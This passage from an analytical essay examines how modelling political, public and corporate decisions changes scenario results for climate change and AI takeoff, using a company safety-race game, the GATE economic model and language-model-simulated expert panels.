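Governments adopt similar policies in the modal path and the technical challenges group, but the second group ends about 0.7°C warmer because clean technology stays expensive. A modeller who had fixed policy in advance could have found this difference, but not that the responsiveness of political institutions is among the most important factors, along with how people perceive climate change and the future cost and effectiveness of clean technology. SESYNC's *How Politics, Society, and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change* (2022) quotes Moore as saying that a small change in political responsiveness or public support can sometimes set off a cascade that drastically changes emissions for the rest of the century.

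Emissions in the modal path were close to what countries had pledged under the Paris Agreement, although the team had not used the pledges to design or calibrate the model. This is encouraging, but the match is only with pledges, which governments may not keep.

The shares are also easy to misread. Moore concludes that the Paris targets remain largely out of reach, while dana1981 reports that they are within reach in about three quarters of the same runs, assuming that people will also remove some 750 billion tons of carbon dioxide from the air by 2100. The model does not include technology for this, so dana1981 had to add that decision separately.

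Modelers can also measure how much politics matters by running a simulation with and without it. *Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party* (2024) simulates voters who punish the governing party when unemployment rises. It compares temperatures in runs with and without elections, and calls the difference "political uncertainty". The same comparison would suit a takeoff model. The AI Futures Model already provides the runs without politics, since its dates assume that nobody deliberately slows progress.

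### One uncertain number and two expectations

The race game between two AI companies is simple enough to show what an analyst misses when she varies only the technology. She doesn't know how dangerous unsafe development is, so she draws the maximum risk *p* uniformly between 0 and 1. Each company chooses safe or unsafe development for the whole race, with payoffs taken from Fernández Domingos and Han.

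If a company expects its rival to be safe, safety is the better choice when *p* is above 0.515, which happens in about 48 per cent of the futures. If it expects its rival to race, safety is better only when *p* is above 0.921, which happens in about 8 per cent. In the 40 per cent or so where *p* falls between these thresholds, the better choice depends on what the company expects its rival to do.

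More generally, if the company thinks its rival will be safe with probability *q*, it expects to earn 5.4 + 53.6*q* from safety and (68 + 53.6*q*)(1 − *p*) from racing. The share of futures in which safety pays is therefore

(5.4 + 53.6*q*) / (68 + 53.6*q*).

A company that has no idea what *q* is, and so sets it at 0.5, should choose safety in 34 per cent of the futures. An inspection agreement that raised *q* to 0.7 would increase this to 41 per cent without changing the technology. An analyst who samples *p* a million times but assumes that everyone races will report 8 per cent, and her ensemble can't show any benefit from inspections.

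The percentages depend on the range she chose for *p*. If *p* is drawn from 0.5 to 1, they become 97 and 16 per cent, but expectations still matter a great deal.

They also depend on the assumption that companies maximise their expected payoff. The volunteers who played the game chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time at maximum risks of both 0.6 and 0.9. If the analyst programmed her companies to behave like those volunteers, the risk would hardly affect their choices over that range, and she would have a third answer. Nobody has the data from real AI companies that she would need to choose between the rules.

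### What exists for AI

Nobody seems to have published a validated model of AI in which companies, governments and the public respond to one another while the technology improves. Several projects have built or proposed parts of one.

*GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, is an economic model in which investment responds to AI progress. Spending on chips and research increases the computing power and efficiency available to AI, which lets it take over more work. The economy grows, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The AI Futures Model, by contrast, takes the leading company's computing power as an input. In an optional part of GATE, investors are unsure how much computing power automation will require and revise their beliefs as results come in.

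In Epoch AI's GATE model, one imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions, choosing whatever gives a representative household the most valuable consumption over time. Epoch AI did this to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. The planner has no rival, so it never has to decide whether to cut safety to stay ahead. A user can test what a tax or subsidy would do, but the model has no voters who might demand one after an accident. GATE is therefore much more useful for studying how investment could speed up AI than whether a government would slow it down.

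Language models could also supply the decisions. *Generative AI for climate governance and acceptability-constrained policy design* proposes linking a simulated society to a climate model. A policy takes effect and reduces emissions only if the simulated public accepts it. After a rejection, emissions continue, and the worsening climate may change minds later. An AI version could replace the climate model with a takeoff model. But Pham and colleagues warn that a language model may match people's average choices in the race game while miscalculating the state of the game. Such an error could carry over into every later year of a run.

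### A panel of simulated experts

Language models can also write the rules of a scenario generator. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which had not been peer reviewed, Ross and Ross (2026) used a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to play five experts discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The simulated experts agreed on 15 factors, such as policy stringency and public acceptance, and gave each three possible states. They then scored how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of every other, from −3 to +3. This takes 1,890 scores, which would exhaust most human panels.

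The method, called cross-impact balance, adds up the scores and treats a future as consistent only if every factor is in the state with the highest total. In an AI version, public alarm might score +2 for strong regulation, and rivalry with China +1 for weak regulation. If nothing else mattered, strong regulation would have the higher total, so a future that combined alarm, rivalry and weak regulation would be inconsistent. This is more systematic than the way the Centre for Future Generations pruned its 512 combinations, though the scores are still judgements.

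The simulated experts also rated their confidence in each score. The computer then varied the scores over 10,000 runs, using a standard deviation of 0.2 for scores given with the most confidence and 1.5 for those given with the least. If both scores in the AI example had the lowest confidence, weak regulation would come out ahead in roughly three runs in ten. Ten simulated stakeholders, including one for industry and one for civil society, then compared four of the resulting pathways and chose one. Three more simulated experts turned the chosen pathway into numbers for energy models.

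In the chosen pathway, German climate policy stays at medium strength until 2040 and becomes strict in 2045. This is the scenario's central political decision, but nobody in the simulation makes it, even though 18 simulated people worked on the scenario. The change is drawn at random, because the panel classed policy stringency as a factor that moves between periods with fixed probabilities. The panel also judged that poor progress on emissions makes governments tighten policy, but under the method's rules that judgement apparently could not affect the timing.

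Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of discussion, so a reader can look up the reasons for any score. This is an advantage over a workshop that records only its conclusions. The discussion doesn't prove that the scores are right, though, and five experts played by one model may share its mistakes. Ross and Ross suggest that human experts could review or overrule the panel at each stage, which seems wise. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, find that language models can turn a written description into a model with feedback loops, but that work on validating such models is still fragmented.

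### The price of adding decisions

Every simulated actor adds parameters. A model with ten uncertain inputs, each either high or low, has 1,024 combinations, and 100,000 runs can cover each about 98 times. Adding ten more inputs for politics raises the total to over a million combinations, and the same number of runs can cover fewer than one in ten of them.

Feedback also magnifies small errors in estimating its strength. Suppose each extra point of public support leads to policies that create *g* further points. The total gain is then 1/(1 − *g*) points, which is 5 if *g* is 0.8 and 10 if *g* is 0.9. If *g* reaches 1, support keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it. Hardly any survey could distinguish 0.8 from 0.9, especially if the effect takes decades to appear.

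Modellers may therefore find what they were looking for. Moore told Roberts that her team built its model "to be tippy" in order to capture sudden change. The model left out a public backlash against rapidly rising carbon prices, which she would add in a later version. Drew Shindell, a climate modeller outside the team, suggested that it also left out alarming news reports about fires in electric cars. Both would slow climate action, so the model may well be too optimistic.

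*Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) is even more open about the source of its results. It combines a small model of public opinion with a climate model, and sets the parameters so that opinion tips in about half of the runs. The model can show how a committed minority might change a majority's mind and how much harm a delay would cause. But because the modellers chose the share of runs that tip, it isn't evidence of how likely opinion is to tip. Readers of a model of AI's future should likewise check whether the modeller's settings built in any striking result. If governments halt training in 60 per cent of futures because the modeller chose a level of public alarm that makes halts common, that figure is an assumption of the model and not a finding.

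Results also become harder to trace. When a run of the AI Futures Model gives an early date, a user can look for the technical input responsible. In a combined model, the date might be early because research sped up, because a frightened government spent heavily on a national project, or because the faster research led to that spending.

### Leaving decisions out is also an assumption

A modeller who leaves decisions out still has to assume something about them. Brian Beckage, one of Moore's co-authors, argues in an article published by his university, UVM, that feedbacks between society and the climate will limit emissions, and that models with fixed emissions paths miss this. Leaving out a feedback because nobody has measured it amounts to assuming that its strength is exactly zero, which is often a bad guess.

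Drawing decisions at random, independently of events, is a guess too. Suppose that takeoff lasts either 12 or 36 months and that governments need either 9 or 24 months to act, with each value equally likely. If the two are independent, governments act in time in 75 per cent of futures. If a fast takeoff frightens them into acting quickly and a slow one lets them delay, they act in time in every future. If a fast takeoff confuses them and they act quickly only when it is slow, they act in time in half. The values and their frequencies are the same in all three cases, so the different results come from how the two are linked. An analyst who leaves that link unspecified and draws the two independently is therefore assuming the 75 per cent figure.

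This reply justifies including decisions, but it doesn't make an invented rule reliable. Which decisions to simulate depends on who will use the model. Moore points out that a policymaker who wants to know the effect of her own choices needs to be able to set policy herself. A planner preparing for floods needs to know what policy is likely to be. In the hospital case, the health minister should be able to test her own halt or licensing law and see how the simulated rival company and foreign government respond. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy backup computers should want the minister's decisions simulated as well.

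The minister's analyst could use role-play to estimate the rules themselves. She might run five sessions with a slow takeoff in the briefing, five with a moderate one and five with a fast one, and record how often the rival joins a halt. If it joins in one, three and four sessions respectively, she can give the generator a rule linking the rival's decision to the speed of AI progress. The rule would be very rough, since three sessions out of five are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. She should therefore enter the whole range, along with a rule in which speed makes no difference, and check whether her preferred policy does acceptably well under each.
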